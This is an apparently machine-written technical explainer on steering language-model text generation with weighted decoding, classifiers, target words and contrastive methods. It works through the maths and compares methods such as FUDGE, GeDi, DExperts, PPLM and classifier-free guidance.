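# Steering text generation with reward models, classifiers and target words, and the loss of fluency when steering is too strong

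## What does it mean to bias a language model's next-token probabilities?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It writes by picking a token, appending it to the text, and computing the probabilities again. Biasing the probabilities means raising or lowering them before each pick, according to an outside score for each possible token. Someone might do this to make the text cheerful, on topic, or free of insults without retraining the model. A well-known weakness is that the text turns strange when the outside score has too much weight.

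Decoding means turning a model's probabilities into text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, uses the term "guided decoding" when an outside function adjusts the model's distribution. The form described here, which adds a weighted score to each candidate, also has an older name, weighted decoding.

### From logits to a chosen token

The pieces that a model picks are tokens: whole words, or fragments of longer words. The prefix is everything the model has to go on at a given step, meaning the prompt plus the text so far. For every token v in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit z(v), and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

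$$p(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them sum to one. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0. Softmax gives these probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 100 to all three would not change the probabilities. Many systems also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature below one sharpens the distribution: at 0.5, the same three tokens get about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002.

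A decoding method then uses these probabilities to choose tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Beam search keeps several partial texts and looks for the one with the highest total probability. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared such methods in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, generating 5,000 passages with each from GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters. About 74% of the greedy passages ended in a repeating loop, compared with 0.3% of human text. Plain sampling avoided the loops, but its text drifted into incoherence. They attribute this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together are drawn too often. Each bad token then becomes part of the prefix for everything after it.

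The usual fix is truncation, which sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, introduced by Holtzman and colleagues, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 0.95. This set grows when probability is spread over many tokens and shrinks when it is concentrated on a few. With k fixed at 40, top-k sampling removes suitable words where hundreds of nouns would fit, and keeps unsuitable ones where only one word fits. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why truncation works. It proves that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model only approximates.

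### The general rule

Steering adds one term to all this. Let s(v) be the steering signal, a number for how well token v fits the goal given the prefix. It might come from a word list, from similarity to a target word, from a classifier that detects an attribute such as toxicity, or from a reward model trained to predict what people prefer. Weighted decoding gives each candidate the score

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(v \mid \text{prefix}) + \lambda\, s(v)$$

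and then applies softmax again over the set of candidates C:

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\, e^{\lambda s(v)}}{\sum_{u \in C} p(u)\, e^{\lambda s(u)}}$$

Here p is the distribution of the base model, which is the unchanged language model, and q is the steered distribution. The steering weight λ sets how much the signal counts. When λ = 0, q equals p. As λ grows without limit, the signal dominates, as Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021) note in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* for a version of the rule that steers towards a chosen word. A negative λ steers away from whatever the signal measures.

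Adding λs to a token's log-probability gives the same next-token distribution as adding it to the logit. The log-probability and the logit differ by log Σ e^z(u), which is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax.

The effect is easiest to see in odds, that is, a token's probability divided by the probability of everything else:

$$\frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_{u \neq v} e^{z(u)}}$$

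Adding λs to z(v) alone multiplies the odds of v by e^(λs), because the numerator of the odds grows by that factor and the denominator doesn't change. When other tokens also carry signals, the same argument applies to each pair of tokens, so the ratio of q(v) to q(u) is the base model's ratio times e^(λ(s(v) − s(u))).

Each equal increase in λ multiplies the preference by the same factor, so the preference grows exponentially with λ. The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of its signal. A weight of 10 on a signal that runs from 0 to 1 is equivalent to a weight of 1 on the same signal rescaled to run from 0 to 10, so weights in different papers are comparable only if their signals have comparable scales.

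### "The soup was"

Suppose the prefix is "The soup was" and only four words are in play. The signal rates how cheerful each word is. This is the whole calculation at λ = 2:

| Token | Base model p | Signal s | e^(2s) | p × e^(2s) | Steered q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.32 |
| good | 0.30 | 0.5 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.52 |
| cold | 0.19 | 0 | 1 | 0.190 | 0.12 |
| joyful | 0.01 | 1 | 7.389 | 0.074 | 0.05 |

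The fifth column sums to 1.579, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the last column. The shift is sensible because "good" overtakes "hot" and the likely words still suit a soup. "Joyful" has the highest signal, but its base probability is so low here that it remains unlikely even after a sevenfold boost.

At λ = 10, the factors are e⁵ ≈ 148 for "good" and e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 for "joyful". Multiplying them by the original probabilities gives 44.5 and 220.3, compared with 0.5 for "hot" and 0.19 for "cold". After normalization, "joyful" has a probability of 0.83 and "good" 0.17, so the sampled text will usually describe the soup as joyful.

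"Joyful" draws level with "good" where their products are equal:

$$0.01\, e^{\lambda} = 0.30\, e^{\lambda/2} \;\Rightarrow\; e^{\lambda/2} = 30 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda = 2 \ln 30 \approx 6.8$$

The base model makes "good" 30 times as likely as the other word, but the other word's signal is half a point higher. Because of this gap, the other word's probability relative to "good" grows exponentially with λ. A large enough λ makes the other word more likely, however large the base model's ratio is.

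Even before the crossover, however, increasing λ starts to lower the probability of "good", the word that is both cheerful and sensible. That probability peaks at about 0.64, near λ = 4.2 (ln 69), where "joyful" is as probable as "hot" and "cold" combined.

The effect of truncation depends on whether it is applied before or after steering. Nucleus truncation with p = 0.95, applied to the base model before steering, keeps "hot", "good" and "cold" and drops "joyful", which no λ can then bring back. At λ = 10, "good" then has probability 0.98. The same truncation applied after steering would keep "joyful" and "good" and drop "hot".

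### Measuring the distance: KL divergence and perplexity

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how far the steered distribution has moved from the base model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For the soup example at λ = 2, the terms in the table's word order are −0.145 + 0.280 − 0.055 + 0.072, or about 0.15 nats. At λ = 10 they are −0.011 − 0.098 − 0.004 + 3.666, or about 3.55 nats, nearly all of it from "joyful". Steering towards "joyful" can raise the divergence here to at most ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats, when the word has all the probability.

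Perplexity measures how surprising a text of T tokens is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 12 means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. The last column below gives the base model's perplexity on many draws from the steered soup distribution.

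| λ | hot | good | cold | joyful | Average signal | KL (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 5.4 |
| 2 ln 30 ≈ 6.8 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.99 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 3.55 | 56 |

The price of cheerfulness goes up. Moving from λ = 0 to λ = 2 buys about 0.14 of average signal for 0.15 nats, while moving from 6.8 to 10 buys 0.19 for another 1.57. There is a neat reason for this. Ji and colleagues show that softmax is the solution to an optimisation problem: of all possible distributions, it has the best total of average score and entropy (a measure of spread). Put the steered score into their result and the steered distribution turns out to be the one that maximises

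$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_q[s] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where the first part is λ times the average signal. So λ works as an exchange rate. At weight λ, the last small gain in signal cost λ nats of divergence per unit. In this sense the rule is efficient, since no other distribution over the same candidates gets as much signal for the same KL divergence. That is no help if the signal is wrong about joyful soup. At λ = 10 the average signal is the highest in the table and the sentence is the worst, a small case of over-steering.

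Perplexity is an unreliable measure of fluency, though it is often used as one, with lower values taken as better. In the GPT-2 experiments of Holtzman and colleagues, human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Plain sampling produced incoherent text with a perplexity of 22.73, but greedy decoding scored 1.50, far below human text, because it so often repeated itself. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable to the model each time it recurs, so steered text that falls into a loop can look fluent by this measure. It is therefore more sensible to aim for a perplexity close to that of human text, as nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 achieved with 13.13. The choice of scoring model matters too. Pascual and colleagues used a separate model so that the generator's own probabilities did not determine its score.

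### Other ways to get the same attribute

Prompting changes the prefix but not the base model's probabilities given that prefix. Fine-tuning builds the new preferences into the model's parameters before generation starts. Best-of-n, the simplest way to choose among finished texts, generates n complete texts with the base model and only then applies the outside score.

These categories overlap. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) has a category for hybrids, such as systems that fine-tune a separate model and use it to adjust the main model's next-token distribution. Wang and colleagues also distinguish decoding from methods that alter a model's internal activations while it runs.

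Weighted decoding needs access to token-level logits, which *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) identifies as an obstacle with models available only through a company's interface, such as GPT-4. The steering signal also requires extra computation at every step. Prompting has neither problem, and according to *From Instruction to Output* (2026), it also offers broader control. However, prompting has no single number that can be adjusted to make the effect stronger or weaker by a known factor.

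### Poems and small talk, 2017 to 2019

An early version of the rule appears in *Hafez* (Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues, 2017), which describes a poetry generator built on a recurrent neural network, the kind of language model that came before today's transformers. Users could move sliders for features such as alliteration, word length, cursing, sentiment and repetition. Each slider set the weight on one feature, and the system added the weight times the feature's value to a word's log-probability. Requested words got a flat +5 and banned words −5, which by the odds rule multiplies or divides their odds by about 148. In 71% of 62 sessions with paid online workers, the worker found a setting whose poem they rated above the default one.

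In *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018) replaced the sliders with four trained scorers for repetition, contradiction, relevance and word choice. Their system learned how much weight to give each scorer by comparing its own continuations with human ones. For each partial text, it considered only the base model's ten most likely next words. They also tried scoring candidates only after the base model had finished them, but the candidates were too similar for the choice among them to matter much. Human judges preferred the steered continuations of novels to the base model's in 47% of comparisons, and the base model's in 32%.

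Neural dialogue models around 2018 were dull, answering nearly everything with some version of "I don't know". *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (Baheti, Ritter and colleagues, 2018) added two terms to the decoding score, one rewarding replies that share the topic of the user's message and one rewarding replies close to it in meaning. Human judges found that the replies had more content and were about as plausible as before. The researchers set both weights by reading the outputs for 12 development examples and keeping the values that looked best, which suggests that the method was sensitive to the weights.

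*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) shows how a chatbot's replies changed as the weight λ on a steering signal was raised to extreme values. One signal was word rarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. When someone said they were studying law, the chatbot replied at λ = 0 that it sounded like a lot of fun. At λ = 3 it added a question about how long the person had been studying. At λ = 7 it answered "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at λ = 10 it produced a string of rare fragments in no particular language. A second signal measured similarity to the other speaker's last message. Asked about going for coffee, the chatbot mentioned Starbucks at λ = 5 and was listing drinks by λ = 11. The weight at which replies stopped making sense varied between examples, so no single weight was safe for all of them.

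Some moderate weights did help. Over 100 crowdworkers chatted with each of 28 versions of the system, and penalising repetition improved every aspect of conversation they rated. For rarity, λ = 4 was the most engaging setting, though it made the replies somewhat less fluent and sensible. For similarity to the last message, no tested weight did better than zero. This surprised See and colleagues, who had read 100 examples and thought λ = 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore its partner. At that setting, the crowdworkers rated the chatbot a slightly worse listener, and its score for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41 on a four-point scale.

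That study compared weighted decoding with conditional training, which fine-tunes the model on examples labelled with the attribute. Conditional training changed word rarity over a much narrower range than weighted decoding did and failed to learn similarity to the last message at all, but its replies were mostly well formed. Weighted decoding could force almost any feature into the text, at the risk of "going off-distribution when the weight is too strong". *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a rival technique, cited the dialogue study for the view that weighted decoding is difficult to control and often sacrifices fluency and coherence.

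## How do target words and classifiers supply the steering signal?

Weighted decoding needs a score for every candidate token at every step. The easiest source is a target word the user types in. A classifier takes more work because someone has to train it, but it can detect attributes such as formality or toxicity that no short list of words captures. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2019 and 2023 on GPT-2 and its contemporaries, and systems from 2025 and 2026 still use the same formulas.

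### Target words

The simplest signal is a list of target words, usually called a bag of words. To steer towards the topic of space, someone lists words such as "planet" and "orbit", and s(v) is 1 for each listed word and 0 for every other word. Dathathri and colleagues used this as a baseline, multiplying the probability of each listed word by 11 before rescaling, which is the same as setting λ = ln 11 ≈ 2.4.

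Giving a bonus to a target word such as "orbit" does nothing to bring the text to a point where the word would fit. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) tuned the weight of a baseline that used such a bonus, but it still often just repeated the list of target words.

Keyword2Text, the method of Pascual and colleagues, spreads the bonus over related words. It relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, learned so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If **g**(v) is the embedding of candidate v and w is the target word, the signal is

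$$s(v) = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{g}(v), \mathbf{g}(w))\bigr)$$

The method needs no training because it uses GloVe, a public set of existing word embeddings. At λ = 5, the target word, with similarity 1, is boosted by a factor of 148, a word with similarity 0.5 by about 12, and an unrelated word not at all. Steering towards "village" would therefore also favour words like "town" or "rural", and once those are in the prefix, the base model gives "village" a higher probability. When GPT-2 Large had to fit five unrelated words into 90 tokens, 73% of the words appeared at λ = 10, compared with 52% when only the target words themselves were boosted. The formula sets negative similarities to zero so that it never penalises a word the base model favours. Pascual and colleagues suggest keeping the negative values when steering away from a concept.

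With several target words, the "guide closest" rule scores each candidate by its similarity to whichever missing word it resembles most:

$$s(v) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \max_{w \in W_t} \cos(\mathbf{g}(v), \mathbf{g}(w))\Bigr)$$

Here W_t is the set of target words that have not appeared by step t. A word leaves the set when it or another word with the same stem appears, and steering stops when the set is empty. Adding up the similarities to all the missing words, as an alternative, made the text far more repetitive. It amounts to steering towards the average of their embeddings, which may not be near any of them.

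None of this guarantees that a word appears. For that, Keyword2Text raises the weight as space runs out:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0 \exp\left(\frac{c\,(t - t_n)}{T - |W_t| - t_n}\right)$$

T is the maximum length, t_n is the step at which the last target word appeared, λ₀ is the starting weight and c sets how fast the weight grows. Suppose T = 90, all five target words are still missing, λ₀ = 5 and c = 3. The weight then doubles about every 20 tokens and approaches 100 by token 85. Pascual and colleagues report that any reasonably large c works and mention 100, which makes the weight rise much more steeply than in this example. At token 85 there is room for exactly five more words, so the method sets λ to infinity and the missing words fill the remaining places. The method also discards any end-of-text token that the model produces before all the target words have appeared. These two rules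 guarantee that the words appear, but whether they make sense in context depends on how well the earlier, weaker steering has prepared the text for them.

Another limit is that GloVe has a single vector for "bank", whether the text is about rivers or money. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes steering towards a word by changing a model's internal activations. As a baseline, it used the difference between the input embeddings of the word to produce and the word to avoid. The target word appeared, but the text around it was confused or still mixed with material about the other word. This suggests that a single vector per word is a rough guide to meaning even inside modern models. The result bears on Keyword2Text only indirectly, because Keyword2Text adds to logits instead of changing activations.

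### Bayes' rule, one token at a time

Many attributes have no target word. A formal letter does not contain the word "formal", and a toxic comment may consist entirely of harmless words. Classifiers handle these cases, and the usual justification for using them is Bayes' rule. If a is the attribute, then

$$p(\text{text} \mid a) = \frac{p(\text{text})\, p(a \mid \text{text})}{p(a)} \propto p(\text{text})\, p(a \mid \text{text})$$

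The base model supplies p(text), and a classifier supplies p(a | text), the probability that a given text has the attribute. The denominator is the same for every text and drops out. In principle one could sample whole texts from the base model and keep only those with the attribute, but if one text in 10,000 has it, that means about 10,000 attempts for each success. The rule also holds for a single token:

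$$p(v \mid \text{prefix}, a) \propto p(v \mid \text{prefix})\; p(a \mid \text{prefix}, v)$$

Taking logarithms turns this into weighted decoding with s(v) = log p(a | prefix, v) and λ = 1. Any other λ raises the classifier's probability to the power λ. Setting λ = 3 has the same effect as three independent classifiers all returning the same probability. The output is then an exaggerated version of what the base model would write given the attribute, rather than a sample of it.

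Unlike a score for the cheerfulness of "joyful", a classifier's log-probability can never rise above zero. If the classifier gives one token 0.99 and another 0.90, even λ = 10 favours the first by a factor of only 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6, so the choice among tokens that all fit the attribute well still depends mostly on the base model. The penalty for tokens that fit badly has no limit. At λ = 10, a classifier probability of 0.01 divides a token's weight by 10²⁰.

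The difficult part is p(a | prefix, v), the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, because most of that text does not exist yet.

### Classifiers for unfinished text

FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, trains a classifier to predict this quantity. Yang and Klein start with finished texts that carry a label, such as formal or informal. They cut each text off after every token and give each prefix the full text's label. An 80-token formal email yields 80 training examples, and the first few may be as short as "I am". From enough of these, the classifier learns how often a text that begins in a certain way turns out to be formal. During generation, FUDGE runs the classifier on the text so far plus each of the base model's 200 most likely next tokens, multiplies the classifier's probability by the base model's, and rescales the results. Such a score, which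 predicts from a prefix how the finished text will turn out, is close to a value function in reinforcement learning.

Because FUDGE predicts ahead, it can choose words that lead to a target word several steps later. When steered towards the topic of space, it continued the prompt "The issue focused on" with a sentence about "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". The word "ship" was not on the list of space words, but it led naturally to "Earth", which was. In another example, FUDGE had to finish a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have been a reasonable next word but would have come too early, so FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

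For couplets, Yang and Klein combined three small classifiers: one for metre, one for whether the line would end on the right rhyme sound, and one for whether a sentence would end there. If the attributes are independent given the text, their probabilities multiply, so FUDGE adds the three log-probabilities to the logits. They trained the classifiers on 10 million passages generated by the base model, GPT-2 Medium, which contained virtually no correct couplets. For topics, the classifier takes a prefix and a word and estimates how likely the word is to appear later. FUDGE then averages the log-probabilities of all the listed words and multiplies the average by four, as though four words drawn at random from the list had to appear.

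Yang and Klein note that multiplying the classifier's output by a constant λ would make the control stronger or weaker. They chose not to do this because only λ = 1 agrees with Bayes' rule. In *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*, Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022) instead found λ crucial and made it the main setting of their method, CAIF.

CAIF also needs no special training and can use any existing text classifier. Sitdikov and colleagues counted roughly 10,000 of them on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. At each step, the method takes the base model's 100 most likely tokens, appends each to the prefix, runs the classifier on the result and adds λ times the classifier's log-probability to the token's score. It then samples from the best 20. To save time, it can skip steps where the base model's distribution has low entropy, meaning the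 next token is nearly settled. With one entropy threshold, CAIF steered only half of the steps and lost little control.

To steer text away from an attribute such as toxicity, one can either reward the opposite class or give the attribute itself a negative weight, and the choice matters a good deal. If x is the probability that a text is toxic, the first method uses a factor of (1 − x)^λ with a positive λ, and the second uses x^λ with a negative λ. For two tokens with toxicity probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, the first method at λ = 5 favours the safer token by a factor of about 1.6, while the second at λ = −5 favours it by a factor of 100,000. Rewarding non-toxicity therefore hardly separates tokens that are all fairly safe, whereas a negative weight still strongly favours the safest. In tests by Sitdikov and colleagues, the negative weight reduced toxicity more and also gave lower perplexity.

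An off-the-shelf classifier is trained on complete texts, so it can misjudge unfinished ones. Given "The film was not", a sentiment classifier may return a low probability of praise, although the next words could be "just good but brilliant". FUDGE addresses this by training its classifier on prefixes. *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (2026) applies the same token-level rule to strings that describe chemical ingredients, where the classifier also has to estimate a property of the complete reaction from part of the string.

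The other obstacle is computation. Scoring every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands takes tens of thousands of classifier runs per step, so FUDGE scores only 200 candidates and CAIF 100. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPer*, changed the classifier's output instead. Their classifier processes the prefix once and returns a table with a row for each possible next token and a column for each of six preferences, such as concise, playful or suitable for a young child. They built it from a 160-million-parameter model and used it to steer one with 7 billion parameters. Like FUDGE's classifier, it is trained on prefixes that carry the label of the full text. Su and colleagues tried weights (λ) from 0.05 to 0.8 and used 0.8 for most tests, slightly below the weight of 1 in Bayes' rule.

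CLIPer combines preferences by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the preferences are independent. This assumption fits poorly with its table, where each token's entries add up to one across the six preferences. No token can therefore score 0.9 on both "concise" and "playful", even though a text could easily be both.

### Two language models as one classifier

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a single run. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used this to make a classifier that covers the whole vocabulary at once. They start with a class-conditional language model, which learns from texts that each begin with a code for their class, such as "positive" or "negative". With one code the model predicts how a positive text would continue, and with the other how a negative one would. Call the two distributions p⁺ and p⁻. If both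 classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text so far, including the candidate token, is positive:

$$p(a \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{p^+(x_{1:t})}{p^+(x_{1:t}) + p^-(x_{1:t})}$$

The probability of the earlier tokens is already known from previous steps, so each new step takes only two runs of the guiding model, one per code. Krause and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10,000 times less computation than running an ordinary classifier on each token. GeDi also divides the log-probabilities by the length of the text and multiplies them by a learned constant, which they found made generation more reliable for texts of varying length. Without the division, evidence from a long prefix would pile up until one more token could hardly change the class probability.

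GeDi then applies the weighted rule with λ above 1, followed by a filter. The filter ranks tokens by class probability and keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose steered probabilities add up to at least a set total. It also keeps every token whose class probability is above a threshold, and gives the rest probability zero. Nucleus sampling is similar but ranks tokens by how likely they are. GeDi's filter can remove a very likely word because it belongs to the wrong class, so GeDi steers more strongly than it would with the weight alone.

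Comparing two classes has another benefit, which Krause and colleagues illustrate with film reviews. Reviews are a convenient source of labelled praise and complaint, but a model trained on them also picks up reviewers' habits and gives words like "cinematic" a high probability whatever the subject. The invented numbers below show what happens after "The soup was", assuming that there are only three possible next words and that the words before them are neutral.

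| Token | Base model p | Positive reviews p⁺ | Negative reviews p⁻ | Class probability | Steered at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| bland | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| cinematic | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Sampling directly from the positive-review model would describe the soup as "cinematic" 60% of the time. Steering the base model with log p⁺ alone would cause the same problem at higher strengths, because p⁺ is higher for "cinematic" than for "good", and "cinematic" would become the more likely word from about λ = 8. Comparing the classes avoids this. Both review models give "cinematic" the same probability, so its class probability is 0.50, which favors neither class. More generally, if both distributions contain a factor h(v) for how often reviewers use a word, h(v) appears in the numerator and in both terms of the denominator,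 so it cancels.

Human ratings support this. Krause and colleagues had models continue the openings of book chapters in a positive or negative tone. When the class-conditional model wrote positive text by itself, annotators thought 61% of it resembled a film review. When the same model only guided GPT-2 XL, the figure was 2%, about the same as for unsteered GPT-2 XL.

The cancellation removes only what the two classes share. If unhappy reviewers mention plots and actors more than happy ones do, those words count as evidence of negativity, and steering towards a negative tone will make them more common. This may have happened to some extent with one version of the guide, where 16% of the negative continuations resembled film reviews, compared with 3% for unsteered text.

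That version had learned only to predict the next token. Krause and colleagues preferred to train the guide both to predict the next token and to name the correct class of the whole text, because language models turned into classifiers tend to be less accurate than classifiers built for the purpose. With this combined training, 7% of the generated text was review-like in the same negative condition.

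GeDi can also take a target word. Krause and colleagues trained a version on news articles from four sections. Each article had a topic name in front and was labeled "true" if the name matched the article and "false" if it did not. At generation time, they could use a word that had not been a topic name in training, such as "space" or "climate", and the text often followed that topic, at least after short, neutral prompts.

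DExperts takes the same contrast and adds it to the logits directly. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one small model on text with the desired attribute, the expert, and another on text with the unwanted attribute, the anti-expert. With z, z⁺ and z⁻ for the logits of the base model, expert and anti-expert, the steered distribution is

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(z + \lambda\,(z^+ - z^-)\bigr), \qquad q(v) \propto p(v)\left(\frac{p^+(v)}{p^-(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

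In the soup example this multiplies "good" by 9, divides "bland" by 9 and leaves "cinematic" alone, so at λ = 1 "good" ends up with 0.99, compared with 0.92 under GeDi with the same two review models. DExperts uses r = log(p⁺/p⁻) as its signal, while GeDi, leaving aside its length scaling and the evidence from earlier tokens, uses −log(1 + e^(−r)). The two signals are nearly equal for a token that clearly belongs to the wrong class, at −3 and −3.05 when r = −3. But when r = 3, and the token clearly belongs to the right class, DExperts adds 3 and GeDi adds −0.05. GeDi therefore mostly lowers the probability of unsuitable words, while DExperts also boosts suitable ones, with no upper limit on the signal.

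This lack of an upper limit makes truncation more important, and Liu and colleagues truncate before they add the experts. They used λ = 2 to reduce toxicity and λ = 3.2 to control sentiment.

The experts need only modest training. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues used about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and 1.4 million that none had. Fine-tuning for about three minutes on about 650 toxic comments and an equally small set of non-toxic ones was enough to reduce toxicity usefully. The experts can be much smaller than the base model and need access only to its output. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

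It might seem odd to train the expert on internet comments, since even polite comments are hardly model prose. The reason is the same cancellation. Both models learn to write like commenters, and subtraction removes that. Liu and colleagues also tried an anti-expert without an expert, by letting the base model take the expert's place:

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl((1 + \lambda)\,z - \lambda\, z^-\bigr)$$

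This variant needs no examples of good text, but one side of the comparison now produces text like the web at large and the other produces text like angry comments. The difference between them therefore includes everything typical of comments, rude or not. The variant still reduced toxicity but lost fluency and diversity, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the less effective contrast.

### Steering through hidden activations

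The Plug and Play Language Model, or PPLM, starts from the same Bayes' rule and uses it in another place. Dathathri and colleagues leave the logits alone and change the internal state from which the model computes them. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for each earlier token, and these are all it consults about the past when it predicts the next one. Writing H for this stored history, PPLM adds a change ΔH, which starts at zero and grows in small steps:

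$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \eta\, \frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\kappa}}$$

The gradient ∇ points in the direction that raises the attribute's probability fastest, η is the size of the step, and κ controls how strongly the formula evens out steps of different sizes. For each new token, PPLM runs the model forward, applies the classifier, backpropagates the gradient to the stored vectors and shifts them. It typically repeats this 3 to 10 times. Then it runs the model once more with the shifted vectors and samples from the new probabilities, with extra terms to keep the text close to the base model.

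The classifier can be tiny, because it works on the language model's own hidden states. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single layer with about 1,000 parameters per attribute, on top of a model with 345 million. For topics they trained nothing at all. The signal is the logarithm of the total probability of the listed words w₁ to w_k:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{t+1}(w_i)$$

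PPLM also uses a bag of words here, with the same goal as adding a bonus to each listed word. The results differ because a shift in the stored history that makes "laws" or "physics" more likely tends to make other scientific words more likely too. In one sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" both came before the first word from the list. Keyword2Text also favours related words, but it uses a fixed table of embeddings, while PPLM uses the model's own associations in context.

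In PPLM, doubling η changes the probabilities by an amount that depends on the whole network, so the odds rule of weighted decoding does not hold. The method also needs access to the model's internals and is slow. Krause and colleagues measured about 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM on GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.06 for the plain model and 0.095 for GeDi. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists PPLM as classifier-guided decoding, although the method works on activations.

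A method from 2025 uses gradients without touching the activations. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, begin with an ordinary draft from the base model. The gradient of a classifier, or of another scoring function, shows which word at each position would improve the draft's score, and the method samples a "bias token" there. These tokens need not form a sentence. The base model then writes the text again, with a penalty on each candidate that grows with its distance from that position's bias token:

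$$\text{score}(v) = z(v) - \lambda\, r\, \lVert \mathbf{m}(b) - \mathbf{m}(v) \rVert^2$$

Here b is the bias token, **m** is the language model's own embedding table, and r rescales the penalties so that their overall size matches that of the logits, which makes the effect of λ more consistent from step to step. After several rounds, the method returns the draft with the best score. It is in effect Keyword2Text with a classifier choosing a new target word for every position.

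### The prompt as its own contrast

Classifier-free guidance needs neither a classifier nor a second model. It comes from image generation, where developers wanted pictures to follow their captions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried it over to text. Treat the prompt c as the attribute. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text belongs with this prompt is proportional to how much likelier the prompt makes the text:

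$$p(c \mid \text{text}) \propto \frac{p(\text{text} \mid c)}{p(\text{text})}$$

The base model can compute both parts. It runs once with the prompt and once without, and the difference between the two log-probabilities is the steering signal:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(v \mid c, x) + \lambda\,\bigl[\log p(v \mid c, x) - \log p(v \mid x)\bigr]$$

where x is the text written so far. Sanchez and colleagues use a guidance strength that equals 1 for ordinary prompting, so λ here is their number minus one. A word that the model would have written anyway gets no bonus, and a word that it favours only because of the prompt gets a large one. Their illustration begins "Today in France,". If the model ignores the prompt, it may continue with chickens laying eggs. Ordinary prompting gives citizens celebrating Christmas, and stronger guidance gives Bastille Day.

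Unlike image models, which usually need special training to work without a caption, language models can already work without a prompt because their training data includes plenty of text that starts in the middle of something. The method runs the full model a second time at every step, which nearly doubles the computation.

The comparison run can have its own prompt, called a negative prompt. The formula then subtracts log p(v | c̄, x), where c̄ is the behaviour to move away from. This is useful for chatbots because it can isolate a single instruction. Sanchez and colleagues asked the chatbot GPT4All to respond enthusiastically to a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It gave a flat summary without guidance, but at λ = 4 it opened with "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

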